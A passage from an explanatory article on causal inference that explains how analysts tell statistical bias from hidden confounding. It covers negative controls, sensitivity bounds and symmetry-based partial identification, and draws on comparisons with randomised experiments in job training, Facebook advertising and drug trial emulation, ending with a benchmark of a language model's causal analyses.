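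Both methods made far more false detections than the roughly 0.6 expected from a 5% test on 12 variables, possibly because the fitted curves did not match the device's true response. That mismatch would be statistical bias, which comparing environments is not designed to remove.

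## How can an analyst tell which bias a model has?

An analyst can detect statistical bias in observational data by comparing the model's predictions with recorded outcomes. Detecting hidden confounding usually takes outside information, such as a randomised trial or a variable that the treatment cannot affect. Without it, an analyst can still work out how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to change the conclusion.

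### Checks on the model's fit

In the earlier worked example, the causal function was x + 0.5x², the regression function was 2x + 0.5x², and the analyst fitted the straight line 1 + 2x. Standard checks on held-out cases would expose the line's statistical bias:

- Residuals, the actual outcomes minus the predictions, average 0.5x² − 1 at each x, which is exactly the statistical bias.
- A calibration check compares each prediction with the average outcome among the cases that received it. Cases with a prediction of 5 average 6, and cases with a prediction of 1 average 0.
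- A richer model, here a quadratic, has an expected loss of 3, compared with the line's 5. The difference of 2 is the line's mean squared statistical bias.

With a small training sample, the residuals also include the chance error of one particular fit. The analyst can estimate that error by refitting the model to resampled data.

The quadratic model passes all these checks, but it predicts 6 at x = 2, whereas setting X to 2 would give an average outcome of 4. Passing shows only that the model has learned the regression function. Janzing and Schölkopf's estimate of confounding strength does respond to hidden confounding, but it also responds to overfitting and relies on strong assumptions.

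Calibration is a weak check on its own. In the earlier example where an illness affects people at both extremes of body weight, linear regression predicts 6/7 for everyone with the treatment and 2/5 for everyone without it. Those are the true averages of the two groups, so the model is perfectly calibrated, yet it estimates an effect of 16/35 for a treatment that does nothing. Plotting the residuals against body weight would reveal the mistake, because untreated people of normal weight average 0.4 below their prediction and other untreated people average 0.6 above it.

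For treatment effects, the analyst should run the checks separately in each treatment group and look most closely at people whose treatment was unusual. In the example where doctors treated most of the severe cases, the two fitted lines explained 94% of the variance, but outcomes for the few untreated patients with the highest severity averaged 2.5 above the untreated group's line. Without such patients, no check could have found the error.

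### When several models agree

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan raised the financial assets of American workers in a 1991 survey. Eligible workers had $19,559 more than the rest. After using random forests to adjust for income, age and other characteristics, the researchers estimated an effect of $9,002 with a partially linear model and $7,949 with a model that let the effect vary between people.

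The gap between the two estimates is smaller than either standard error, so assuming a constant effect probably did little harm. But their agreement is not evidence about confounders missing from both models, such as the characteristics of workers' employers, and the same was true of the estimates of the return to schooling. Adjusting for the measured characteristics removed more than half of the raw difference, which is a reason to worry about the unmeasured ones.

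Agreement between models is also weak evidence against statistical bias if the models share a flaw. In the body-weight example, linear regression gives 16/35 whether or not it includes weight. Disagreement can be more informative. Models that adjust for the same variables and estimate the same quantity should converge on the same answer as the data grow, even if hidden confounding makes that answer wrong. Differences too large to be explained by sampling error therefore point to statistical bias in at least one model.

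### Negative controls

A negative control outcome is a variable that the treatment cannot affect but that shares the real outcome's confounders. For example, a vaccine can't prevent infections in the first few days after the injection. If vaccinated people have fewer infections in those days, the two groups probably differed to begin with. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a COVID-19 vaccination study in which Dagan and colleagues used negative controls to refine the list of variables they adjusted for.

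In Model A, where X = C + N_X and Y = X + 2C + N_Y, suppose the analyst also records a negative control, V = C + N_V, which X does not affect. Regressing V on X gives a slope of 1/2 instead of 0, which reveals the confounding. The error in the estimated effect on Y is 1, twice as large, because C affects Y twice as strongly as it affects V. The analyst would need to know this ratio to calculate the bias from the negative control. A control that does not share the important confounder would show no association with X, so finding no association is weak evidence against confounding unless there is good reason to think the control shares that confounder.

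A negative control can also fail because of statistical bias, even without hidden confounding. The treatment in the body-weight example has no effect on the outcome, so that outcome could serve as a negative control. Linear adjustment gives a false effect of 16/35, but comparing people of the same weight gives an effect of zero. An analyst whose control fails should try a more flexible adjustment for the measured variables. If the false effect disappears, statistical bias is the likely cause. If it persists in a model that fits well, hidden confounding or selection is more likely.

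### Comparison with a trial

An analyst can measure both biases with a randomised trial on the same population, because the trial estimates the mean outcome under intervention. In the invented population of workers, average pay in a trial would be $35 an hour with a degree, while graduates in the records average $38. A model that predicts $37 then has a confounding bias of $35 − $38 = −$3 and a statistical bias of $38 − $37 = +$1.

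With real data, the gap between a trial and the observational data can have other causes. Demirel and colleagues try to tell these causes apart by checking where the gap is largest. They use the observational data to fit models that predict who enters the analysis, who gets the treatment and how treated people fare. They then check whether the gap tends to be larger for people whose selection, treatment or outcome is harder to predict.

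Suppose that half the patients in each of two groups have a hidden risk factor, which raises the chance of a bad outcome under treatment from 20% to 60%. If everyone received the treatment, 40% would have a bad outcome. In the first group, doctors treat 90% of patients with the risk factor and 10% of those without it, so 56% of treated patients have a bad outcome. A model that lacks data on the risk factor can predict treatment in this group no better than a coin toss. In the second group, doctors treat 90% of patients whether or not they have the risk factor. Treatment is easy to predict, and the rate of bad outcomes among treated patients is the correct 40%. Confounding bias is therefore larger where treatment is harder to predict.

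The theory predicts a different pattern of correlations for each cause:

| Cause of the gap | Correlation with selection errors | Correlation with treatment errors | Correlation with outcome errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden variable that affects the outcome is distributed differently in the trial | Zero | Zero | Positive |
| Hidden confounding | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| A hidden variable affects both selection and outcome | Positive | Zero | Positive |
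| Treatment and outcome both affect selection | Not zero | Not zero | Not zero |

These patterns depend on how the hidden variable's influence varies between patients. If doctors were most undecided about patients for whom the risk factor didn't matter, treatment would be hardest to predict where there was no confounding, and the expected correlation could vanish.

Demirel and colleagues simulated each cause of bias 200 times. With hidden confounding alone, the expected correlation with treatment errors was statistically significant in 96% of runs. This fell to 48% when the hidden variable also had a different distribution in the trial. When treatment and outcome both affected selection, adding another bias made little visible difference to the pattern. The simulated trials had 50,000 people, and the method was less reliable with 2,000, so it may not work well for most real trials.

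The method also assumes that the predictive models are accurate in large samples. If the outcome model fits some patients badly, both its errors and its apparent gap from the trial will be large for those patients. The gap would then correlate positively with outcome errors alone, which is the same pattern that a difference between the two populations produces. The analyst therefore needs to check for statistical bias before interpreting the correlations.

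The case study used the Women's Health Initiative, which included a randomised trial and an observational study of hormone therapy after the menopause. The observational study had suggested that combined therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but the trial found that it raised the risk. Many treated women in the observational study had started therapy before enrolling and had continued because they had no early problems, so women who did have early problems were missing from the treated group.

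Demirel and colleagues followed earlier researchers in correcting for this by counting women as treated only if they had never used the therapy before and started it soon after enrolment. The table gives hazard ratios, where a value above 1 means a higher risk with therapy.

| | Trial | Observational study, original | Observational study, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.28 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
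| Stroke | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.29 |

Before the correction, the gap correlated positively with selection and outcome errors and negatively with treatment errors, which fits selection by treatment and outcome. The correction moved the selection and treatment correlations towards zero, but the outcome correlation did not fall. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the two populations still differed in some hidden way, and a simulation with both problems produced similar changes. A poorly fitting outcome model could also explain the result.

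The researchers also deliberately created confounding by hiding age and menopausal status from the corrected analysis. The treatment and outcome correlations both rose, as the theory predicts. This is the most convincing part of the case study because the researchers knew what they had changed. The original diagnosis is less impressive because earlier work had already identified the selection problem.

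### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Without a trial or a negative control, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much bias a hidden confounder of a given strength could cause. Chernozhukov and colleagues developed a version that works with flexible models. Their short estimand is what a perfect learner with unlimited data would estimate after adjusting for the measured confounders Z. The long estimand also adjusts for the hidden confounder C. If Z and C together cover all the confounding, the long estimand is the causal effect, and the difference between the two estimands is the confounding bias left after adjusting for Z.

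For the partially linear model, the size of the difference is

|ρ| × √(R²_Y × R²_X / (1 − R²_X)) × S

- R²_Y is the share of the outcome's remaining variance, given X and Z, that C explains.
- R²_X is the share of the treatment's remaining variance, given Z, that C explains.
- S is the square root of the outcome's remaining variance divided by the treatment's, both of which the analyst can estimate.
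- ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting C causes in the outcome model and in the treatment model.

In Model A, C explains half the variance of X and two-thirds of the variance of Y that X leaves unexplained. S is √1.5, and the absolute value of ρ is 1. The formula gives √(2/3 × 1) × √1.5 = 1, which equals the known bias.

A strong confounder causes no bias if ρ is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example X = C² and Y = θX + C, where C is standard normal. C explains all the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome, but C and C² are uncorrelated, so omitting C does not bias the estimate of θ. Analysts usually set ρ to 1 to be cautious.

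The formula keeps the same form for the average effect of a binary treatment whose effect varies between people. In that case, R²_X measures how much C improves the average precision of predicting treatment, where precision is one divided by the variance.

An older approach, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how much the hidden confounder can change anyone's odds of treatment. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that this assumption is stronger than necessary, because the bias depends on averages rather than on the most extreme person. An analyst who finds odds easier to think about can convert a limit on the odds into a limit on R²_X. For example, if the confounder can at most double or halve anyone's odds, R²_X in the partially linear model is at most 1/9.

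**A worked bound.** In the 401(k) study, employers that offer a plan may also add money to their workers' accounts, so the employer's characteristics could confound the estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues assumed that these characteristics would explain another 3% of the total variance in assets, based on the largest contributions that employers usually make. The measured variables explained 28%, so R²_Y is 0.03/0.72, or about 0.042. They also assumed that the characteristics would explain another 2.5% of the variance in eligibility, on top of 11.4%, so R²_X is 0.025/0.886, or about 0.028. The published figures imply that S is about $120,600. With ρ set to 1, the largest possible bias is

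√(0.042 × 0.028 / 0.972) × $120,600 ≈ $4,200

The effect of eligibility would then be between about $4,800 and $13,200, or between $2,497 and $15,582 after allowing for sampling error. The more flexible model gave a similar bias and a lower limit of $1,383.

The robustness value, which Huang and McCartan also used, does not require the analyst to specify a scenario. The version used here allows for sampling error. For the partially linear model it was 5.4%, meaning that a hidden confounder that explained less than 5.4% of the remaining variance in both eligibility and assets could not bring the lower confidence limit to zero. For the flexible model it was 4.5%.

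To judge whether such a confounder is plausible, the analyst can benchmark it against a measured variable by leaving that variable out, seeing how much predictive power the models lose, and asking what would happen if the hidden confounder were equally strong. A confounder as strong as income could have overturned the 401(k) result, but one a quarter as strong as income, or one as strong as having two earners in the family, could not. No measured variable had a ρ above 1/2 in absolute value. Setting ρ to 1/2 instead of 1 raises the lower limit from $2,497 to about $4,600.

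These results are fairly good evidence that eligibility raised financial assets, provided that employers' characteristics matter much less than income. They also depend on the quality of the machine learning. The bounds are centred on the estimated short effect, so statistical bias in that estimate would shift the whole interval.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes an application at the travel company Booking.com that examined whether adding a product such as a taxi transfer to a hotel booking leads customers to make more accommodation bookings over the next six months. Loyal customers may do both, and the company could measure loyalty only indirectly. The original data covered more than 20 million trips, but the published numbers come from a simulated dataset, for which the researchers knew the true effect.

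| | Effect on later bookings |
|---|---|
| Estimate assuming no hidden confounding | 0.123 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 0.107 to 0.139 |
| Bounds if hidden confounding is as strong as membership variables | 0.084 to 0.162 |
| Lower confidence limit for those bounds | 0.071 |
| True effect | 0.070 |

The analysis correctly showed that the effect was positive, but the true effect was just below the lowest limit. The actual bias was 0.053, about a third larger than the benchmark allowed. Membership was a sensible comparison because it resembles loyalty, but a hidden confounder can be stronger than a similar measured one.

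The robustness value for the simulated data was 4.8%, again allowing for sampling error. In the company's real analysis, the lower bound became negative when the team used all the loyalty measures together as the benchmark. Data scientists and experts at the company thought confounding that strong was implausible and concluded that the effect was positive. The sensitivity analysis made the disagreement specific, but the conclusion still depended on their judgement.

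### Narrowing the interval with symmetries

Such bounds are an example of partial identification, which means finding every causal effect consistent with the data and the assumptions. The resulting interval may be too wide to use. *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification* (Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) narrows it by using knowledge that some changes to the treatment would not affect the outcome, the same kind of knowledge that justifies data augmentation.

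For example, let X₁ be a standard normal variable that is independent of everything else and has an effect of 1. Let X₂ = C + N_X have no effect, and let Y = X₁ + 2C + N_Y. Regression gives both treatments a coefficient of 1, and the mean squared confounding bias is 2. Suppose the analyst assumes that it is at most 2.7. The possible effects h₁ and h₂ are then all the pairs that satisfy

(h₁ − 1)² + 2(h₂ − 1)² ≤ 2.7

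The effect of X₁ could be anywhere from −0.64 to 2.64, so its sign is uncertain. If the analyst also knows that changing X₂ has no effect, h₂ must be 0. The error in the coefficient of X₂ then accounts for 2 of the allowed 2.7, which leaves (h₁ − 1)² ≤ 0.7. The effect of X₁ must therefore be positive, between 0.16 and 1.84.

If the software for calculating bounds does not let the user add a constraint, the analyst can alter the treatments in the data and run the software unchanged. If the symmetry is exact, bounds that contained the true effect will still contain it, because the alteration weakens the confounding without changing the causal function. But the new bounds are not always narrower. In the example, adding noise with variance 2 to X₂ and keeping the limit of 2.7 narrows the interval for X₂ from (−0.16, 2.16) to (−0.32, 1.32), but the interval for X₁ stays the same.

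Symmetries are often only approximate. If altering the treatment could change the mean outcome by up to ε, the analyst can widen the new interval by ε at each end and keep only the part that overlaps with the original interval, so the result is never wider than the original. Akbar and colleagues prove, for a model that limits the strength of confounding, that the overlap still contains the true value if the original interval did.

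They tested the method on the optical device on which Janzing's shrinkage methods had failed. When they used flips, rotations and shifts of the image, the bounds still contained the true values and were sometimes about ten times narrower. Augmentation had not previously produced a useful single estimate for this device, so the same knowledge worked better for estimating an interval.

Another experiment used images of handwritten digits in which a hidden variable affected both each digit's colour and its recorded label. The images were altered slightly at random, and one version of the analysis also used these alterations as an instrument.

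| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Average width | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bounds | 99.3% | 0.692 | 0.293 |
| Altered images | 98.9% | 0.560 | 0.191 |
| Altered images, alteration as instrument | 98.0% | 0.491 | 0.155 |

The share of intervals containing the true value fell slightly. Akbar and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample and to model classes that may not contain the right function. Both are sources of statistical error.

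They also studied cigarette sales in 48 American states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 2019. If all prices and incomes rise by the same proportion, demand should stay about the same. Adding this condition made the estimated effect of a neighbouring state's price on demand clearly positive, unless the instrument, cigarette tax, was badly flawed. This suggests that people cross state borders to buy cheaper cigarettes, but the true effect is unknown, so the estimate can't be checked against it.

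### A guarantee for the loss under intervention

Instead of bounding the effect, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, bound a model's expected loss if everyone received a given treatment. For any positive number λ,

loss under intervention ≤ loss among the treated + λΔ + σ²/(4λ)

Here σ² is the variance of the loss across the whole population under intervention. Δ measures how far the data are from a randomised trial. It is the average of (P(X = 1 | Z, C) / P(X = 1) − 1)², and it is zero if everyone has the same chance of treatment. The best choice of λ makes the two added terms sum to σ√Δ. Reweighting the treated cases to match the whole population's measured characteristics can reduce Δ to zero if there is no hidden confounding.

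In the example of the invented workers, high-ability workers have an 80% chance of having a degree and low-ability workers have a 20% chance, so Δ is 0.6² = 0.36 if ability is hidden.

| Predicted wage with a degree | Loss among graduates | σ√Δ | Bound | Loss if everyone had a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | 16 | 18 | 34 | 34 |
| $35 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The loss among graduates favours $38, but the bound correctly favours $35. The bound equals the true loss here because there are only two kinds of worker. In general, the true loss may be lower than the bound.

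An analyst can't calculate Δ when a confounder is hidden. Csillag and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper limit based on how accurately a model predicts treatment from the measured variables. This limit holds however strong the hidden confounding is, but it can be very loose. For the invented workers, the limit is 4, which would raise the bound for the $38 prediction from 34 to 76. The limit would also be 4 in a trial that assigned degrees by coin toss, where the true Δ is zero.

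The analyst must also assume something about σ², such as a maximum possible loss, because the data do not include the losses for untreated people under treatment. A version for finite samples adds the usual term for the capacity of the hypothesis class. The resulting guarantee covers the total loss and does not measure how much of it comes from confounding.

In tests on partly simulated data, the bound with the true Δ was close to the actual loss. The version an analyst could calculate was looser, but still far tighter than an earlier bound. Csillag and colleagues then used voice recordings and other patient data to compare models of how sex affects the progression of Parkinson's disease. On the observed data, two methods based on random forests looked clearly best. After adding the allowance for confounding, the researchers could no longer rank these above similar methods based on boosted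 trees, but both groups still beat the linear models.

This comparison required assuming that the variance of the loss was at most 10⁻⁵. The observed variances were between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, so the limit was cautious, but the data could not confirm that it held for unobserved outcomes.

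## What do comparisons with randomised experiments show?

Researchers can test an observational method by checking whether it reproduces the result of an experiment. They keep the people who received the treatment, replace the randomised control group with untreated people from other records, and estimate the effect again. The error in the new estimate combines confounding bias, statistical bias and chance. Adding a covariate mainly changes the confounding bias, while changing the model alone can affect only the statistical bias and the variance. In the studies that varied both, better covariates usually moved the estimate much closer to the experimental result than more flexible models did.

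### Job training

In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme offered up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group. The economist Robert LaLonde used the results in a 1986 paper to test the observational methods of the time. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) revisits his paper with modern methods.

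Among men, the experiment compared 297 trainees with 425 controls and found that training raised 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the controls with 15,922 men from the Current Population Survey (CPS) or 2,490 men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The trainees had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men.

The table combines LaLonde's estimates with newer ones from Imbens and Xu's *Online Supplementary Materials* (2025). The last three rows all use the same variables.

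| Analysis | Estimated effect, CPS | Estimated effect, PSID |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| Linear regression on age, education and race | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Linear regression, adding marital status and 1975 earnings and unemployment | −$792 | −$1,581 |
| Double machine learning with a penalised linear model | −$762 | −$1,604 |
| Doubly robust estimator with random forests | −$271 | −$1,880 |

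With the CPS group, the unadjusted estimate is $9,756 below the experimental one. Linear regression on all the variables closes 83% of this gap, and the random forests close another 5%. With the PSID group, regression closes 85% and the forests make the estimate slightly worse. Every estimate in the table has the opposite sign to the experimental one.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results from the same programme. They used a subset of 185 trainees and 260 controls whose earnings in 1974 were also on record. The experimental effect in this subset was $1,794, the figure against which Hu and He tested their matching method. Imbens and Xu's estimates show how much the 1974 records contributed:

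| Method | CPS, without 1974 records | CPS, with 1974 records | PSID, without 1974 records | PSID, with 1974 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $1,167 | $1,066 | $428 | $4 |
| Double machine learning, penalised linear model | $1,122 | $1,023 | $404 | $45 |
| Random forest for the outcome only | $703 | $1,074 | −$1,531 | $837 |
| Doubly robust, random forests | $1,429 | $1,550 | −$657 | $1,512 |

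With the PSID group, the extra records moved the doubly robust estimate from $2,451 below the experimental result to $282 below it, but moved the estimates from the two linear methods further away. The new covariates helped only when the model could use them, so the improvement can't be divided neatly between better data and a better model. The standard errors are also large, at roughly $600 to $1,100.

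Much of Dehejia and Wahba's famous success came from restricting the sample rather than from adding covariates or changing the method. With the CPS comparison group and no 1974 records, regression on the same variables gives −$792 for LaLonde's original trainees but $1,167 for Dehejia and Wahba's subset. The experimental effect is only $908 larger in the subset, so the restriction alone cut the error from $1,678 to $627.

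Imbens and Xu also removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group. In LaLonde's original sample, this brought the methods' estimates much closer to each other. With the CPS group, nine methods gave estimates between −$330 and −$604, while the experiment gave +$802 for the remaining trainees. With the PSID group, the estimates ranged from −$3,153 to −$4,688, while the experiment gave +$569. The CPS difference could be due to chance, but the PSID difference is probably too large for that. When nine quite different models give similar wrong estimates, hidden confounding is a more likely explanation than statistical bias. Local job markets are one possible confounder, since the evaluation covered trainees in ten cities and the surveys were national.

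A negative control gives another reason for caution about the better results. Training could not have affected earnings in 1975, before it began, so its true effect on them was zero. In Dehejia and Wahba's subset, the experimental estimate of this effect was $265, less than one standard error from zero. The observational estimates were between −$1,097 and −$1,587 with the CPS group, and between −$1,914 and −$4,347 with the PSID group. The test could not adjust for 1975 earnings and unemployment, so these errors may only mean that those variables are important confounders. Even so, the test does not support the claim that the main analysis removed all the confounding.

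An estimate of the average effect can also be accurate when the estimates for particular kinds of people are far off. In the CPS comparison, the random forests estimated effects for individual trainees ranging from −$5,667 to $7,102. The same method applied to the experimental data gave a range of −$236 to $3,817.

### Advertising on Facebook

The job-training comparisons used control groups from different places and surveys. Advertising experiments avoid this problem because the exposed and unexposed users come from the same target audience. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, studied 15 campaigns that advertisers had run on Facebook as experiments. Facebook never showed a campaign's ads to the control group. Users in the test group could see them, but only some did, partly because the system shows ads more often to people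 with a high predicted chance of buying.

The researchers calculated the experimental estimate by dividing the difference between the randomised groups by the share of test users who saw the ad. For the observational estimate, they ignored the control group and compared test users who saw the ad with those who didn't. Both estimates concern the same users, ads and purchase records, so a difference in population or treatment can't explain a gap between them.

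One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. Seeing the ad raised purchases by 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 103%. The raw comparison gave an increase of 316%, and matching on age and gender alone gave 222%. The researchers then tried five methods with four increasingly large sets of variables:

| Method | Facebook profile and usage | Adding census data | Adding activity by device | Adding Facebook's composite score |
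|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratification | 140% | 136% | 143% | 99% |
| Propensity score matching | 145% | 131% | 143% | 95% |
| Regression | 63% | 61% | 64% | 37% |
| Weighted regression | 126% | 122% | 134% | 100% |
| Regression within strata | 98% | 87% | 96% | 74% |

Propensity score matching compares users who had a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. With this method, the profile and usage variables closed 70% of the raw gap. The census and activity data added almost nothing, but Facebook's composite score closed another 20%. Changing the method by adding regression within the strata closed 17% of the gap with the smallest set of variables and 10% with the largest.

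Ordinary regression was fairly accurate with the three smaller sets of variables but became less accurate when the researchers added the most useful variable. Its confounding bias and statistical bias may have partly cancelled each other out until the new variable reduced the confounding.

The observational estimates were much less accurate in other campaigns. In one, the experimental estimate was a 2.4% increase in purchases, but the raw comparison gave 4,074% and the lowest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group saw that ad, which may have let Facebook's system select a very unusual set of users. In another campaign, the experimental estimate was again 2.4% and the raw comparison gave 126%, but all five methods in the table gave negative estimates. Among the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the observational estimates for seven were consistently wrong by more than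 a factor of three.

Gordon and colleagues also calculated how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the remaining gap. For the retailer's campaign, it would need to explain only about 7% as much of the variation in exposure, and 5% as much of the variation in purchases, as all the measured variables together. For some other campaigns, it would have to be stronger than all the measured variables combined. This calculation attributes all of the remaining gap to confounding, so it would overstate the missing confounder's strength if some of the gap were statistical bias.

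*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a larger study, tested whether richer data and deep learning would solve the problem. It analysed 663 Facebook experiments with 1,673 measured outcomes, and had more than 5,000 variables describing each user. It used deep neural networks for both propensity score stratification and double machine learning.

| | Early steps, such as viewing a page | Middle steps, such as filling a basket | Final steps, such as buying |
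|---|---|---|---|
| Median increase, experiment | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Median increase, stratification | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Median increase, double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Median error, stratification | 128 points | 152 points | 56 points |
| Median error, double machine learning | 115 points | 103 points | 57 points |
| Outcomes where stratification removed over half the raw error | 40% | 43% | 41% |
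| Outcomes where double machine learning removed over half the raw error | 52% | 66% | 60% |

Double machine learning reduced the median estimate by more than half, but the typical error fell much less, and for final steps it didn't fall. The method overestimated some effects and underestimated others, so the median estimate makes it look more accurate than it was. The 2023 journal version by Gordon and colleagues gives slightly different median errors of 115, 107 and 62 points.

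The researchers believe their result is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Facebook chooses each ad through an auction that depends on information about the user at that moment, and it doesn't usually keep all of this information for later analysis. The missing information is a plausible source of hidden confounding. But the study did not compare smaller and larger sets of variables with the same method, so it can't show how much the 5,000 variables helped or how much auction records would add.

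The published figures also contain signs of serious statistical error. In one group of middle-step outcomes, where the experiments found increases of around 56%, about a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were below −100%. An estimate that low implies that a negative number of people would have completed the step without the ad. Hidden confounding alone can't produce this, because the true regression function for a yes-or-no outcome is never negative. Statistical error therefore caused at least some of the failure, but the share can't be calculated from the study.

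### Clinical trials and insurance claims

Medical researchers have tried to close the gap mainly through better study design. To emulate a trial, they write down its rules for who can take part, which treatments to compare and which outcomes to count, then apply those rules as closely as possible to existing records. The RCT-DUPLICATE programme emulated 32 trials using three American insurance claims databases. According to a summary in *Effects of azithromycin in young adults with cystic fibrosis*, the programme found that claims-based emulations can give results similar to those of the original trials.

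The programme selected trials that mattered to regulators and that researchers could potentially replicate with observational data, according to *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* (2025). Its success therefore indicates what is possible with suitable questions, but not how often observational studies of medicines are right.

The emulations' results still differed from those of their trials by varying amounts. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* attributes this variation to design differences between each trial and its emulation. If the patients or their treatment differ between the two, the results can differ even when both are correct. The analysis was exploratory and included at most 31 pairs, so it is stronger evidence that design matters than that any particular design difference made results differ.

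Other comparisons suggest that observational and trial results can agree on average but differ greatly in individual cases. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021) combined 29 reviews and found that the median ratio of the observational effect to the trial effect was 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. But 43.2% of the comparisons had differences classed as extreme, and 17.6% had statistically significant differences in opposite directions.

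Some of these gaps probably aren't caused by confounding. The same analysis cites research on randomised trials that took their outcomes from routine records, such as registries and insurance claims. The ratio comparing their effect estimates with those of traditional trials was 0.80, further from 1 than the 0.92 for observational studies. Both groups of trials assigned treatment at random, so confounding of the treatment can't explain the difference. Routine records may miss or misclassify some outcomes, and trials that rely on them may enrol different patients.

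None of these studies shows how much a more flexible model would have helped. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (2026) found 106 pairs of trials and emulations in 49 studies. Half the emulations used matching to imitate randomisation, and about a quarter used weighting. To separate the effect of design from that of the model, researchers would have to analyse the same emulation with several models and apply the same model to a poorly designed comparison.

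The hormone therapy study that Demirel and colleagues re-examined comes closer to isolating the effect of study design. Counting only women who started the therapy soon after enrolling reduced the gap between the study's and the trial's estimates by more than half for heart disease and by over 80% for stroke. A more flexible model could not have made this correction, because the original treated group was missing the women who had early problems.

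### Benchmarks that include every confounder

Comparisons with experiments are scarce, so developers usually test effect estimators on semi-synthetic data. These data combine real people's characteristics with outcomes, and sometimes treatments, that the designers generate from their own equations, so the designers know the true effect. Jennifer Hill's widely used benchmark began with the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial of home visits and other support for premature infants. She removed a non-random part of the treated group and simulated the children's test scores from their recorded characteristics. The data challenges of the American Causal Inference Conference, in which teams compete to estimate simulated effects, have generally worked in a similar way.

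Nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and outcome in these simulations, so ignorability holds by design. If a method adjusts for all the recorded characteristics, its confounding bias is zero and its score depends only on statistical bias and variance. The simulations are therefore useful for comparing estimators, but a high score is not evidence that a method can handle hidden confounding.

In Ahrens and colleagues' simulation of eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan, the best estimator overestimated the true effect by an average of only $47. For a real analysis of the same question, Chernozhukov and colleagues calculated that employers' characteristics could cause a bias of up to about $4,200. This bias could not occur in the simulation, because its equations did not include employers' characteristics.

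A high score shows that a method can recover effects from data with the curves, sample size and overlap that the designers chose. A low score is often more informative, because an estimator that performs badly with every confounder available is a poor choice for real data, where some confounders are probably missing.

The same limit applies to pretrained causal-effect models, which are neural networks that learn from many simulated datasets with known effects and then estimate the effect in a new dataset without further training. Their estimates can depend heavily on the simulations. For example, the earlier Models A and B produce identical data but have true effects of 1 and 2. Given that data, a network trained only on unconfounded datasets would estimate an effect of 2. A network trained on equal numbers of datasets from both models would minimise its expected squared error by estimating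 1.5.

The network that answers 2 would rank higher on a benchmark without hidden confounders, because it would be exactly right on Model B. On Model A, its error would be twice the other network's.

### Testing automated analysts

Language models can now carry out an entire analysis, from choosing a research design to writing the code. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores the research design separately from the estimate. It has 174 questions about 139 datasets from 73 published papers and three textbooks. For each question, the system has to specify how to identify the effect, including the treatment, outcome and control variables, and then estimate the effect and its standard error.

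OpenAI's GPT-5.3, tested with reasoning and a tool for running Python code, chose the right general strategy for 81.0% of the questions but got every part of the identification right for only 37.9%. Its median estimation error was 13.5%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures are no longer a good guide to what the best systems can do.

| Research design | Median estimation error | Identification fully right | Right strategy | Questions |
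|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for measured confounders | 4.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40 |
| Difference-in-differences: compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 9.7% | 59.7% | 94.0% | 67 |
| Regression discontinuity: compares cases just above and below a threshold for treatment | 21.0% | 11.4% | 95.5% | 44 |
| Instrumental variable | 50.1% | 36.4% | 86.4% | 22 |

The remaining question was about a randomised trial, and the model answered it correctly.

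Some of the identification errors would bias an estimate. In 42 of the 108 incorrect specifications, the model left out control variables that the reference answer required, and in 10 it included variables that could introduce bias, such as ones that the treatment affects. One question was about whether having more sisters changes men's views on gender roles. The published study used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument, but the model chose to adjust for measured variables instead, without naming any.

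Other errors were mostly about terminology. For 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, the model found the right strategy but labelled the result a local average treatment effect instead of a conditional one, the label in the reference answer. The label doesn't affect the estimate, so the 37.9% understates how often the model set up a usable analysis.

The low score for adjustment is also due to one repeated mistake. In 24 questions based on the Infant Health and Development Program, the model described the study as a randomised trial and used no control variables. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" in the questions caused the mistake, which is easier to understand because the original programme did assign families at random. If those 24 answers counted as correct, the model would have chosen the right strategy for 95% of all questions.

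The median error for adjustment questions was only 4.0%, so these mistakes seem to have had little effect on the estimates. Ignoring the confounders can give almost the right number when they cause little bias in a dataset, but it could cause a large error in LaLonde's data, where the unadjusted estimates were wrong by thousands of dollars.

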